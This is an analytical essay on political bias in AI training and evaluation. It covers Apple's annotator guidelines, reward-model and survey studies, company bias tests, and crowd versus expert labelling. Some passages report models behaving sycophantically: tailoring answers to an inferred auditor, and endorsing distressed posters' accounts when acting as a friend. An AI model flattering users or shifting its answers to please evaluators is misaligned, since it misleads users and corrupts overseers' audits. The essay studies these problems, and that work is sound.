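Guidelines can shift a whole team's judgments at once. In September 2025 Politico reported on two sets of guidelines that annotators in Barcelona used to rate Apple's AI models. The annotators worked at TransPerfect, a translation company that also labels data for AI. According to 9to5Mac, they used one set from 2024 until early 2025, and Apple issued the other in March 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office.

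MobileSyrup's *How Apple has trained its AI to respond to Trump’s nonsense* (2025) reports that Apple's older guidelines treated intolerance as harmful behaviour and defined it partly as "a reluctance to embrace diversity and equality". Apple removed that passage and a mention of systemic racism. The new version still classed discrimination as harmful but listed diversity, equity and inclusion policies as controversial.

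Apple also lengthened its list of sensitive topics, which already included gun control, LGBTQ+ rights and disputed territories in general. The March version added DEI, elections, vaccines, Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan. Mentions of Trump rose from three to eleven in a 125-page document, and annotators got more detail on handling questions about him. 9to5Mac reports that the guidance on how the model should behave towards Trump did not change. Annotators also had to pay closer attention to answers about Apple, including any that might disparage its executives.

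Both versions of the guidelines included an example in which a user asks why Trump supporters are "so radical". The older version described this as potential discrimination based on political affiliation. The newer one told annotators to scrutinise the word "radical", because applying it to a whole group could be inflammatory and amount to stereotyping. Since both versions treated the user's wording as a problem, the example is poor evidence of a political reversal, although Politico's critics and defenders both treated it as significant.

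The change on DEI could have had more effect. An annotator using the older definition might have marked down an answer that opposed diversity programmes. With the newer list, the same annotator might mark down an answer that says only that these programmes make companies fairer, because it covers one side of a controversial topic. A conservative could reasonably call the older definition slanted, as a liberal could the newer list.

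Apple told Politico that claims of a shift in its approach or policy were "completely false" and that it regularly updates the topics on which vendors evaluate its models. Phil Shawe, TransPerfect's co-chief executive, also called the claims completely false. He said the company had received more than 70 guideline updates in a year and that none had changed any policy. Politico noted that Shawe didn't specify which claims were false, and 9to5Mac observed that Apple had not denied the specific edits.

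The Apple news site AppleInsider argued that the update was routine. It said that marking a topic as controversial only tells annotators to expect more care, context and evidence in the answer. It also pointed out that Apple had kept its own DEI programmes, which a company trying to please Trump would be unlikely to do.

Neither company disputed the edits, so they seem well established, but the motive is unclear. The timing fits political pressure, but a company might also add elections and vaccines to its list because users were asking about them. The accounts also don't show whether the edits changed the ratings. Apple could have measured that by having annotators rate the same archived answers under both versions.

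### Prompts and trusted sources

A team can judge every answer correctly and still bias the model if its prompts are unbalanced. Suppose 100 prompts contain false claims about immigration, and 90 of those claims make immigrants look worse than the evidence supports. The reviewers rightly reward answers that correct the user. The model then gets nine times as much practice correcting critics of immigration as correcting its defenders, and it may become more likely to doubt the critics' true claims as well.

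Bias can also arise when reviewers choose their own tasks, as they do on OpenAI's Project Lily. People with strong views on immigration may pick prompts about it, which would make the reviewers of those prompts less balanced than the team as a whole.

Lists of trusted sources can introduce a subtler bias. Suppose a team accepts claims only from 12 approved newspapers, and nine of them lean the same way. All 12 will print the same official unemployment figure, so the list works well for routine facts. But newspapers also choose which stories to pursue. If only unlisted outlets on the other side investigated a scandal, a true claim about it has no approved source, and every reviewer who follows the rule will mark it as unsupported. A team can look for this problem by logging the claims it rejects for lack of an approved source and checking a sample against court records, official statistics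 or other primary documents.

### The opinions of tuned models

Researchers have looked for these biases in finished models. Santurkar and colleagues took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center and put them to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They recorded the probability that a model assigned to each option, then compared those probabilities with the answers of 60 American demographic groups. For each question, the match was:

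$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

N is the number of options. W is the distance between the two sets of answers, measured as the average number of places an answer would have to move along the scale to make the sets match. If half a group chose the first of four options and half chose the second, while all of a model's answers were the second, half the answers would have to move one place. W would then be 0.5, and alignment would be 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83.

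OpenAI's davinci was only pre-trained, while text-davinci-003 was also tuned with human feedback. The table shows their average alignment with five groups.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The tuned model matched every group less well, but it moved further from conservatives and poorer people than from liberals and richer people. Part of the general decline came from overconfidence. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one option, such as approval of Joe Biden, and no real group is that uniform. Its answers on religion were closest to those of conservatives, so it didn't lean left on every topic.

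These models are several generations old. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) looked for bias one step earlier, in reward models. They used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on matching topics, in similar styles and lengths. Three open reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, all gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores.

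Fulay and colleagues then trained reward models only on true and false statements. They used four datasets, covering facts from Wikipedia, school science, common misconceptions and everyday facts, and removed the little political content they found. They trained three sizes of model on each dataset, and 11 of the 12 resulting models scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. Larger models usually leaned further left. The lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but on taxation the reward models scored right-leaning statements higher. On the minimum wage, the truth-trained models scored both sides about equally.

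The researchers checked whether false statements and right-leaning ones happened to share wording, such as frequent negatives. A simple model based only on short runs of words reproduced the lean on the dataset of everyday facts, but not on the other three. They didn't find the cause. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have expressed one side's views more naturally, which weakens the test.

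Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with Pew survey data and found that they best matched less-educated people from the American South. OpenAI's tuned models had resembled nearly the opposite group, college-educated liberals. Elle's study and the one by Fulay and colleagues both included UltraRM and a reward model from OpenAssistant, so some of the difference between their results probably comes from the tests. Scoring two partisan slogans is a different task from spreading probability over survey options. If a reward model barely distinguishes between the options, it will look most like groups whose opinions are mixed.

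An average can also hide strong biases on individual topics. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* compared 31 models with legislators, judges and a representative sample of US voters. The models' overall partisan preference looked small only because extreme views on some topics offset extreme views on others. A developer who checks one overall score could miss a strong slant on abortion and an opposite one on taxes, even though users would encounter both.

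### What users perceive

Survey questions differ greatly from what people normally ask a chatbot. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford instead collected 24 models' answers to 30 political questions and showed them to Americans without naming the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgments from 10,007 people, who compared answers directly with one another.

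Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. According to Stanford GSB, people saw almost every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. They rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. When the researchers told a model to be neutral, people perceived less slant, and Republicans' views improved most.

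The most persuasive result is that Democrats also saw a slant. If only Republicans had seen one, their ratings might have reflected distrust of technology companies. Companies have since replaced these models.

### Reviewers, pre-training text or facts

The change between OpenAI's untuned and tuned models suggests that human feedback contributed to the slant. The tuned models also moved towards groups that resemble InstructGPT's contractors. Santurkar and colleagues caution against treating this as proof, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data or the reviewers behind its commercial models. AI21's tuned model stayed close to the untuned ones. Every model, including the untuned ones, represented people over 65 poorly, so the shortage of older contractors can't be the whole explanation.

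Pre-training text could supply associations that later training brings out. If scientific prose and arguments for renewable energy often appear together on the internet, training a model to favour scientific statements might also raise its score for those arguments. This would fit the results from the truth-trained reward models, whose training data contained almost no politics, but nobody has shown that it happened. If larger models pick up more of these associations, that would also explain why they lean further.

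Accuracy may also explain some of the apparent slant. The parties' claims aren't equally well supported on every subject, and a reward model that scores true statements higher should favour the better-supported side on whether humans are warming the climate. Accuracy is a weaker explanation for a slant on labour unions, since people who accept the same facts about unions still disagree about whether to strengthen them. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall doubt that facts explain their results, because most of their questions were about trade-offs between values.

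A company could directly test how much reviewers' politics matter by training two copies of one model with the same prompts and guidelines, using a left-leaning team for one copy and a right-leaning team for the other. If the copies differed greatly, the reviewers' politics would matter a lot. If both leaned the same way by about the same amount, the company should look for the cause in the guidelines, the prompts or the pre-training text. Scoring checkable facts separately from questions of value would then show whether accuracy could explain the remaining lean.

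### Testing a team with mirrored items

A supervisor can test reviewers for bias with mirrored items, which are pairs of answers with the same fault on opposite sides. For example, one answer about the minimum wage might include an unsourced claim that helps supporters, and the other an unsourced claim that helps opponents. Each reviewer should see only one answer from a pair, since anyone who saw both would guess the purpose.

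Suppose reviewers flag a fault in 60 of 100 answers when it helps opponents and in 40 of 100 when it helps supporters. The 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the team probably leans. With only 20 answers of each kind, the margin would be about 30 points, and the same gap would be weak evidence. The team therefore needs a few hundred mirrored items to measure its lean on several topics, and someone has to check that the two faults are equally serious.

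### Reviewers with known politics

If a team knows its reviewers' politics, it can compare the two sides' judgments. Suppose 70% of the reviewers lean left and the rest lean right, and answer A is preferred by 80% of the left-leaning reviewers and 30% of the right-leaning ones. Support for A is 65% in a simple count and 55% if each side gets equal weight. The 50-point gap between the sides is more informative than either total.

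If a panel of three has one reviewer from each side and a third drawn at random from the pool, the bias remains. When reviewers vote by their politics, the first two cancel out and the third decides, so the pool's majority side still wins 70% of the time. A panel with two reviewers from each side would tie. The team can treat the tie as a sign that neither answer is good enough and ask an editor to rewrite one.

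Comparing left-leaning and right-leaning reviewers can't detect a bias that both sides share, and neither can methods that estimate each annotator's bias from votes. For example, a left-leaning and a right-leaning graduate may both underrate an answer written for someone who left school at 16. Reviewers may also misreport their politics if they think doing so will get them more work. In the European Union, where Apple's annotators were based, data protection law treats political opinions as sensitive and restricts how an employer can record them. An outside polling firm could hold reviewers' answers about their politics and give the company only totals for each side.

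### The companies' own results

Anthropic tests its models for political bias by asking for help with the same topic from two opposing positions, such as an essay for each party's healthcare policy, and comparing the responses. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) covers 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader.

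Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the opposing view most often, in 46% of responses, so even it usually argued the requested side without mentioning the other. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%.

OpenAI uses a different test. It has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, written from liberal, neutral and conservative standpoints. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* lists the five faults it looks for:

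- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- expressing the model's own political opinions
- covering the sides unequally
- refusing political questions without good reason

A version of GPT-5 Thinking scores each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (heavily biased).

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reported that GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than the company's earlier models. Answers to neutral or mildly slanted prompts were close to objective, while emotionally charged prompts drew moderate bias. According to The Decoder, strongly liberal prompts drew more bias than strongly conservative ones, though the difference seemed smaller in GPT-5 than before. A percentage reduction is hard to interpret without the starting point, since falls from 0.10 to 0.07 and from 0.50 to 0.35 are both 30%.

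Both sets of results date from late 2025, and both companies have released several models since. The tests are still good examples of what a company can and can't learn by testing itself. Each company chose its own definition of bias, wrote the prompts and used its own model as the grader. OpenAI also tuned its grader on reference answers, which could give the grader the same slant as the chatbot.

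When Anthropic checked its grader against others, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness judgments, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Higher agreement doesn't make the AI graders better judges, because like-minded graders can agree by sharing the same bias. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked.

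The comparison between companies was also uneven. Anthropic tested Claude with a system prompt (instructions the model receives before a conversation) that tells it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can make an appreciable difference. It also lists other limits, including a focus on American politics and single replies instead of whole conversations.

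A high score on mirrored prompts doesn't mean the answers are true. A model could pass by writing two equally misleading essays. The test would also make a model look uneven if it argued that vaccines don't cause autism but declined to argue that they do. It works best on questions of value, where both requests deserve equal help.

Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat the test. Eleven days after publication, it also corrected a mistake, raising the reported rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views from 28% to 35%. Anthropic handled the error honestly, but the correction moved the model from below Grok 4 and Llama 4 to just above both, which shows how easily a ranking can change.

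### Outside audits

Outsiders have less reason than AI companies to choose a test that makes a company's models look good. The survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall is the largest independent example. Like Anthropic's test, it ranked Gemini ahead of OpenAI's models, although the two used different versions of the models. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall argues that technology executives will effectively decide which way their models lean until better ways of measuring bias exist.

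An auditor can also influence the result. Language models tend to adapt their answers to the person they seem to be talking to. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) found that standard political questionnaires partly measure this habit. A model may treat formal survey questions as coming from a researcher and give the answers it associates with researchers. Some of the left-wing slant in earlier audits may therefore disappear when a conservative user asks the same thing in ordinary words. Auditors can check for this by varying who seems to be asking and by using questions from real users.

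Even a good auditor can't tell from the answers alone which part of the process produced a slant. They would also need the successive versions of the guidelines, the prompts, the list of approved sources and some information about who the reviewers are. Companies rarely publish these, and Apple's guidelines became public only through a leak.

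## Editor teams compared with crowd labelling

A company worried about a small team's shared slant could have thousands of strangers judge AI answers instead. Each judgment would cost less, and the company could recruit people who resemble the public. But strangers with little training may miss mistakes that take knowledge or effort to spot. Researchers have had experts and ordinary people judge the same AI answers and the same news articles, with mixed results.

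### Confident answers and hidden errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined what crowd ratings capture. One group of workers on the platform Prolific rated the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them written by AI. A different group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. False claims lowered it much less, so a model trained on these scores would learn more about avoiding refusals than about avoiding false claims.

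Workers also let their general impression of a text affect their answers to specific questions. When the researchers showed them a text that a model had written for a different prompt, workers marked it as factually wrong more often, even though being off topic does not make a text less accurate.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. They checked a sample themselves and found factual errors that the crowd had missed, especially in the authoritative answers. The crowd reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Ratings of assertiveness and quality were correlated at 0.68.

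These models are now old, and the "experts" were the researchers, who knew what they were testing. Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained and well-motivated annotators would reduce the problem, but they didn't test this. Confident prose could fool an editor too. An editor team's advantage here probably comes from requiring members to open the sources and giving them time to do it.

### Ordinary people and trained counsellors

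A more recent comparison, *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), used GPT-5.6's answers to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It tested whether raters noticed when an answer endorsed the poster's account of events, for example by agreeing that a friend had acted out of malice. Two annotators from a university counselling programme rated 60 answers. Ninety-four American adults rated a pool that included the same answers, with about three people rating each answer.

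The lay majority caught 18 of the 30 endorsements that both trained annotators had marked, or 60%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Lay raters reported endorsement in only 14% of the cases where both trained annotators saw none. They caught 86% of the comfort, a higher share than for endorsement, but they also reported comfort in 41% of the cases where the trained annotators agreed there was none.

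The researchers had the model answer each post once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Across about 9,000 answers, the model endorsed the writer's account more often as a friend and offered more alternative interpretations as a therapist. Lay raters found the friend and therapist answers about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. Training a reward model on those scores would do little to make it favour the therapist's approach, even though reducing sycophancy is one of the reasons companies hire reviewers.

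The trained annotators were an imperfect standard, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.80 on comfort but only 0.40 on endorsement. The average lay rating matched the average trained rating at 0.41, so the crowd did much better as a group than its members, whose agreement with one another was 0.08. Two AI graders matched the trained annotators more closely, at 0.63 and 0.65. A company that couldn't afford counsellors for every answer might do better with a few counsellors and a well-tested AI grader than with a larger crowd.

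A common weakness of other comparisons is that the two groups answer different questions. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave the same medical answers to five doctors and ten lay people. The doctors scored accuracy and potential harm, while the lay people scored trustworthiness, clarity and how easily they could act on the advice. Such a study can show that people trust a faulty answer, but not whether they would have found the fault if asked to look for it.

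The same limit applies to *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), which covers problems such as a partner using someone's phone to track them. Participants rated how confident they felt about an answer and how difficult it was to follow. Their ratings did not differ significantly between answers experts called perfect and the rest. Experts called only 22 answers perfect, so the test could have missed a modest difference.

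Expertise also has to match the subject, since even good journalists are lay people when an answer is about chemotherapy. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reconsidered cases where their scores had differed from an AI model's. They switched to the model's judgment more often on questions near their field than on questions in it.

### Two experts and two crowd workers

MultiPref, the dataset in which Zhang and colleagues found so much disagreement, allows a direct comparison of crowd workers and experts on ordinary chatbot answers. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of its 10,461 pairs of answers. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the crowd workers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other.

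The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and in the remaining disagreements one group called a tie. These were the easier pairs, so the groups probably differ more across the whole dataset.

Expertise may not be the reason about one winner in eleven changed. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all the pairs, so two different experts might also have reversed some verdicts. Jha found something similar in another dataset, MT-Bench, where the benchmark's creators and the experts they recruited chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items. That is about as often as experts and crowd workers did in MultiPref. A better test of expertise would have a second pair of experts label the same MultiPref items and measure how often the two pairs disagreed. MultiPref also has no answer key, so it can't show which group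 was right.

The differences mostly cancelled out when Jha used the labels to rank six AI models, and experts and crowd workers produced the same order. This was partly luck, since one pair of models was less than a percentage point apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. Jha estimates that with ten models, changing the annotators would have an 86% chance of changing the order, and with twenty, a change would be almost certain.

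A company comparing two very different models could therefore use either group. The same reasoning doesn't apply to training, because a reward model learns from each pair and not from an overall ranking. Jha expects the choice of annotators to affect reward models but didn't train any to test this. All three AI graders in the study agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. This may be because their developers had trained them on crowd preferences, but Jha had no way to check.

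### Lay groups and professional fact-checkers

The best case for crowd labelling comes from news. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, obtained 207 articles that Facebook's systems had selected for possible fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Mechanical Turk workers read only headlines and opening sentences. The researchers combined the workers' ratings in groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

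The fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. Ratings from a group of eight lay people who could see the publisher's name had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly lower than 0.62. With 22 people, the correlation was 0.66, which was significantly higher.

That comparison somewhat favours the crowd. Averaging three fact-checkers' ratings removes some of their individual errors, so the average is easier to match than any one fact-checker's ratings. If each pair of fact-checkers agrees equally well, a correlation of 0.66 with their average corresponds to about 0.57 with a single fact-checker, a little below 0.62. The result is still impressive for people who hadn't read the articles.

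A group of 26 could also tell true articles from the rest fairly well. Given one of each, it would rate the true one higher 86% of the time. It did best on articles where the fact-checkers were unanimous. Individual members often misjudged headlines, so a company that hired one crowd worker per answer would get none of the benefit of using a group.

*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers had about 90 ordinary Americans, along with professional fact-checkers, judge each of 135 popular news stories. Two of the researchers explain the result in *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021). A single professional agreed with the other professionals' most common verdict 72.8% of the time. Simple votes by random or politically balanced crowds matched it less than 63% of the time, and votes by crowds with high political knowledge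 matched it 64% of the time. The best machine-learning methods for combining crowd answers reached 68%, compared with 69.4% for professionals on the articles used for that test.

The two studies gave their crowds different jobs.

| | Allen and colleagues | Godel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | Flagged by Facebook, from mainstream and low-quality sources | Popular stories from low-quality sources |
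| Age of the stories | Often months or years | Under 72 hours |
| What lay people read | Headline and opening | Full article |
| Crowd compared with professionals | About level | Clearly worse |

Sanderson and Tucker think the choice of articles could explain much of the gap, because in their unpublished research people judged mainstream news better. Timing also matters, because many people have heard whether a story was true by the time it is a year old.

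Chatbot answers include both kinds of claim. A crowd may do well on an answer about a famous hoax but badly on one about a benefit rule that changed recently, and Full Fact found that chatbots made this sort of error about rule changes. An editor who can phone the department or read the new regulation has an advantage in checking such answers.

*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* notes that professional fact-checkers are subject to human error and bias, and that sometimes only one organisation checks a claim. For *NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI news reporting, a senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that experts had marked true and an AI grader had marked false. The AI grader had found an error or a real ambiguity in 60% of these cases.

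### Britannica and Wikipedia

Encyclopaedias offer a rough comparison of balance. Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu compared articles about American politics in Britannica, which experts write, with matching Wikipedia articles. They measured slant by counting phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress used more often. Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards the Democrats and were more slanted overall, but the gap shrank as an article went through more revisions. Wikipedia's articles were also longer, and the two encyclopaedias hardly differed in slant per word. This method measures which party's vocabulary an article resembles, so it can't determine whether the article is fair.

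Feng Shi and colleagues estimated Wikipedia editors' politics from their past edits and found that articles by politically mixed teams were of higher quality than those by like-minded teams or teams of moderates. The pattern was clearest for political articles but also appeared in articles on social issues and science. The finding is a correlation, and the editors were volunteers who chose to work on those articles. It fits other research that Allen and colleagues cite, in which politically balanced groups made better judgments than homogeneous ones.

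Wikipedia is hard to classify as either a crowd or a team. Anyone can join, but its editors follow detailed rules, argue about sources and correct one another. A company could copy the part that seems to matter by hiring editors who disagree politically and requiring them to agree on a text.

### The case for journalists

NewsGuard sells journalists' ratings of news sources and data about false claims. In *Why the ‘Wisdom of the Crowd’ Can’t Make Generative AI Safe* (Kane and McCoole, 2023), the company argues that a crowd can judge an AI answer about scrambling an egg, but not one about whether Covid vaccines work. It says that people tend to believe claims that suit their politics, and that contractors are often underpaid and poorly trained. It concludes that trained journalists who apply published, apolitical criteria would provide better data.

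The argument about motivated reasoning is sound but limited. Kane and McCoole support it with the findings of Godel and colleagues and with research in which fewer than 20% of the public could spot a false claim in the news. But that figure describes individuals, while the case for crowds depends on combining many people's judgments. Kane and McCoole don't mention the study by Allen and colleagues, which was almost two years old by then.

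The article's evidence for journalists is weaker. When NewsGuard tested chatbots with 100 false stories, ChatGPT repeated 80 of them using GPT-3.5 and all 100 using GPT-4. The tests showed a serious problem in those models, but not that crowd data had caused it or that training on journalists' data would fix it. The article ends by inviting readers to contact the company about its products.

Journalists also face distrust that accuracy alone won't overcome. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of Republicans, and half of Americans overall, thought fact-checkers were biased. Bozarth and colleagues studied how Reddit's moderators could identify misinformation. A quarter of their participants distrusted professional fact-checkers. Nearly half preferred signals from ordinary users and moderators to expert labels, because those signals helped them work out what a poster had intended.

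### The case for users

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that when users need to agree with a model's decisions, developers should train and test it on those users' judgments. They exempt tasks with one right answer, such as counting how often a name appears in a document, where disagreement is error. Identifying sexist or political language requires people to draw on their own beliefs, and their disagreement is part of what the developer needs to know.

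They warn that detailed guidelines can produce agreement on something nobody believes. In a story they retell, researchers at UCLA worked hard to get consistent ratings of violence on television, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. An editor team with a very precise definition of balance could make a similar mistake while still reporting high agreement.

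Kraus and Kroll, who work at Cisco, tested their approach on two filters meant to catch controversial questions for a workplace chatbot. Across 7,795 questions, the filters agreed barely more often than chance would predict, and the stricter one caught 988 questions that the other let through. The researchers took 50 of these and asked 80 people, chosen to resemble the chatbot's expected users in language, education and location, whether each question needed a subjective or value-based answer. Most of the questions got a "yes", so the researchers recommended the stricter filter.

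The recommendation goes further than the survey supports. Participants never said whether the chatbot should answer a question about capital punishment, and a person can think the question needs a value-based answer and still want the chatbot to answer it. Even well-chosen participants are of limited use if the company asks them the wrong question.

Larger projects have tried to collect the public's views directly. PRISM, mentioned earlier for its inconsistent ratings, covers 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and includes representative samples from Britain and the United States. It links each rating to information about the rater, so researchers can see how groups differ. But each conversation has only one participant, so, as Jha points out, researchers can't use PRISM to see whether two people would have judged the same answer alike.

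Community Alignment, a 2025 dataset from a project led by Meta researchers, contains almost 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries. In a related survey of 15,000 people, preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models did. If both answers in a pair take the same outlook, people with a different outlook can't choose an answer that reflects theirs, however representative the crowd is. The researchers therefore had models write deliberately different answers. An editor team could do the same before it compares answers on a contested topic.

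In August 2025 OpenAI published a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world, who judged how its models should respond to difficult requests. Their views mostly matched the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed some of the rules where they didn't. The company still decided which changes to adopt, so in Coyne's terms the public gave evidence but did not exercise authority.

### Consistency and cost

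A team can build up shared knowledge in a way a changing crowd can't. *From Noise to Nuance* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares crowd labelling with qualitative research, where the same people write the categories, apply them and revise them as they learn. Crowd workers usually get a fixed list of labels and little context. They can leave at any time and have little reason to report that a category doesn't fit. An editor team that discusses hard cases is closer to qualitative research.

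The quality of crowd labels can also fall without warning. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes a fact-checking task that researchers ran in four batches. They inspected judgments of the statements that workers most often got wrong, and found that 27 of 186 looked random in the first batch, compared with 166 of 220 in the fourth. A company that tested the crowd only at the start would have missed the decline.

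Crowds' clearest advantage is cost. Allen and colleagues paid $0.15 a minute, and each rating took about 36 seconds, so ten ratings of an article cost about $0.90. Their fact-checkers could spend up to 30 minutes on an article. At the $50 an hour that Project Lily reportedly pays, half an hour would cost $25, almost 28 times as much. Specialists can cost far more. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models, offered experts $250 an hour.

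The gap is smaller for long chatbot answers, because nobody can read 500 words and check the claims in 36 seconds. Improving the instructions also costs less than hiring better annotators. When the same developers improved their instructions, the share of answers on which all three annotators agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75%.

### Resistance to manipulation

The risk of manipulation depends on how the company recruits raters. Suppose 100 volunteers vote on an answer and the honest vote is 60 to 40 for the right verdict. Someone with 21 fake accounts can reverse the result. If the company instead invites 100 users at random and 1% of all accounts are fake, it will invite one fake account on average. Allen and colleagues recommend inviting raters for this reason, and warn that systems that let people choose what to rate are easier to attack.

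*Responsible Language Model Design for Complex Populations* (Fleisig, 2026) includes research that found public leaderboards vulnerable to manipulation when they rank AI models by people's preferences. Strategic voting was one of the methods tested.

An editor team is much harder for an outsider to join than a labelling crowd, and the company knows who its editors are and can compare their work over months. But each editor has more influence than a crowd labeller, and the employer has more influence too. One dishonest editor in a team of 12 might handle a twelfth of the answers. A manager who rewrites the guidelines changes all the answers, as critics believed Apple had done. Editing a document would not change the views of 10,000 independent crowd labellers, although whoever writes their questions still has a good deal of power.

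### Values from the public, facts from editors

The evidence suggests dividing the work as Collective Constitutional AI does, but with editors in place of the language model. A representative group could decide what a fair answer to a question about the minimum wage should include, and editors could make sure the answer's figures are right.

A single sentence can involve both jobs, which makes the work hard to divide. For example, "Higher minimum wages have modest effects on employment" reports research, but "modest" is also a judgment. The editors could supply the numbers and let the public group choose between wordings.

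### Easy answers for the crowd, hard ones for experts

Another design has a crowd read everything and sends difficult answers to editors. Suppose 500 of 10,000 answers are faulty. Crowd ratings cost $0.90 per answer, and an editor's check takes 15 minutes, or $12.50. If the crowd catches 60% of the faulty answers and wrongly flags 14% of the sound ones, as Chi and colleagues' lay raters did with endorsement, it will send 1,630 answers to the editors. If the editors miss 20% of the faults they see, the results are:

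| Design | Cost | Faulty answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Editors check everything | $125,000 | 100 |
| Editors check what the crowd flags | About $29,400 | 260 |

The second design costs three-quarters less, but most of its missed answers never reach an editor. Those 200 are also likely to resemble one another, because they will be the confident, agreeable answers that ordinary readers tend to trust. Training on the results could therefore teach a model to write more of them.

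The company therefore can't treat the crowd's approval as proof that an answer is easy, or rely on the difference in quality between the models that wrote the answers. When Jha used a rule to settle ties within each group, experts and crowd workers disagreed on about half of MultiPref's pairs, whether the two models were close in quality or far apart. Sorting by subject is safer, so the company could send answers about medicine, law or this week's news straight to editors, along with a random sample of everything else.

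### Approval from people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, gets volunteers to add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and the system looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Its basic formula predicts user u's rating of note n:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the average rating and i_u is how generously the user tends to rate. The numbers f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale that the system estimates from past ratings, without asking about anybody's politics. When the user and the note are on the same side, the product of f_u and f_n is positive and raises the predicted rating. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after the system has allowed for people favouring their own side. In the original version, X showed a note as helpful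 if i_n was at least 0.40.

Suppose μ is 0.2, all users are equally generous, and 90% of the raters are on one side, at +1, with the rest at −1. A partisan note has an f_n of 0.5 and an i_n of 0.1. The majority rates it 0.8 and the minority −0.2, for an average of 0.70. A second note has an f_n of 0 and an i_n of 0.45, so both sides rate it 0.65. A simple average would favour the partisan note, but Community Notes would show only the second.

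This is close to Stray's idea of maximum equal approval, except that the sides come from voting patterns instead of a survey. It also protects against a one-sided pool better than a majority vote does. Someone trying to cheat would have to build accounts that seemed to belong to both sides, which takes more work than creating 21 fake ones. Reliable sources are still needed, and *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* suggests that users recognise this.

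Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace its third-party fact-checkers with a crowd labelling system. Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*, conclude that crowd labelling is valuable but can't replace professionals. de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025), in *The trust-consensus paradox*, argue that decentralised fact-checking struggles on polarising topics. A true correction may never appear if one side won't accept it.

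X can leave a post without a note when the two sides disagree, but a chatbot has to give some reply to a user who asks about abortion or immigration. A company that used this method would still need editors to rewrite the answers that didn't satisfy both sides, and a rule for what to do when no accurate version does.
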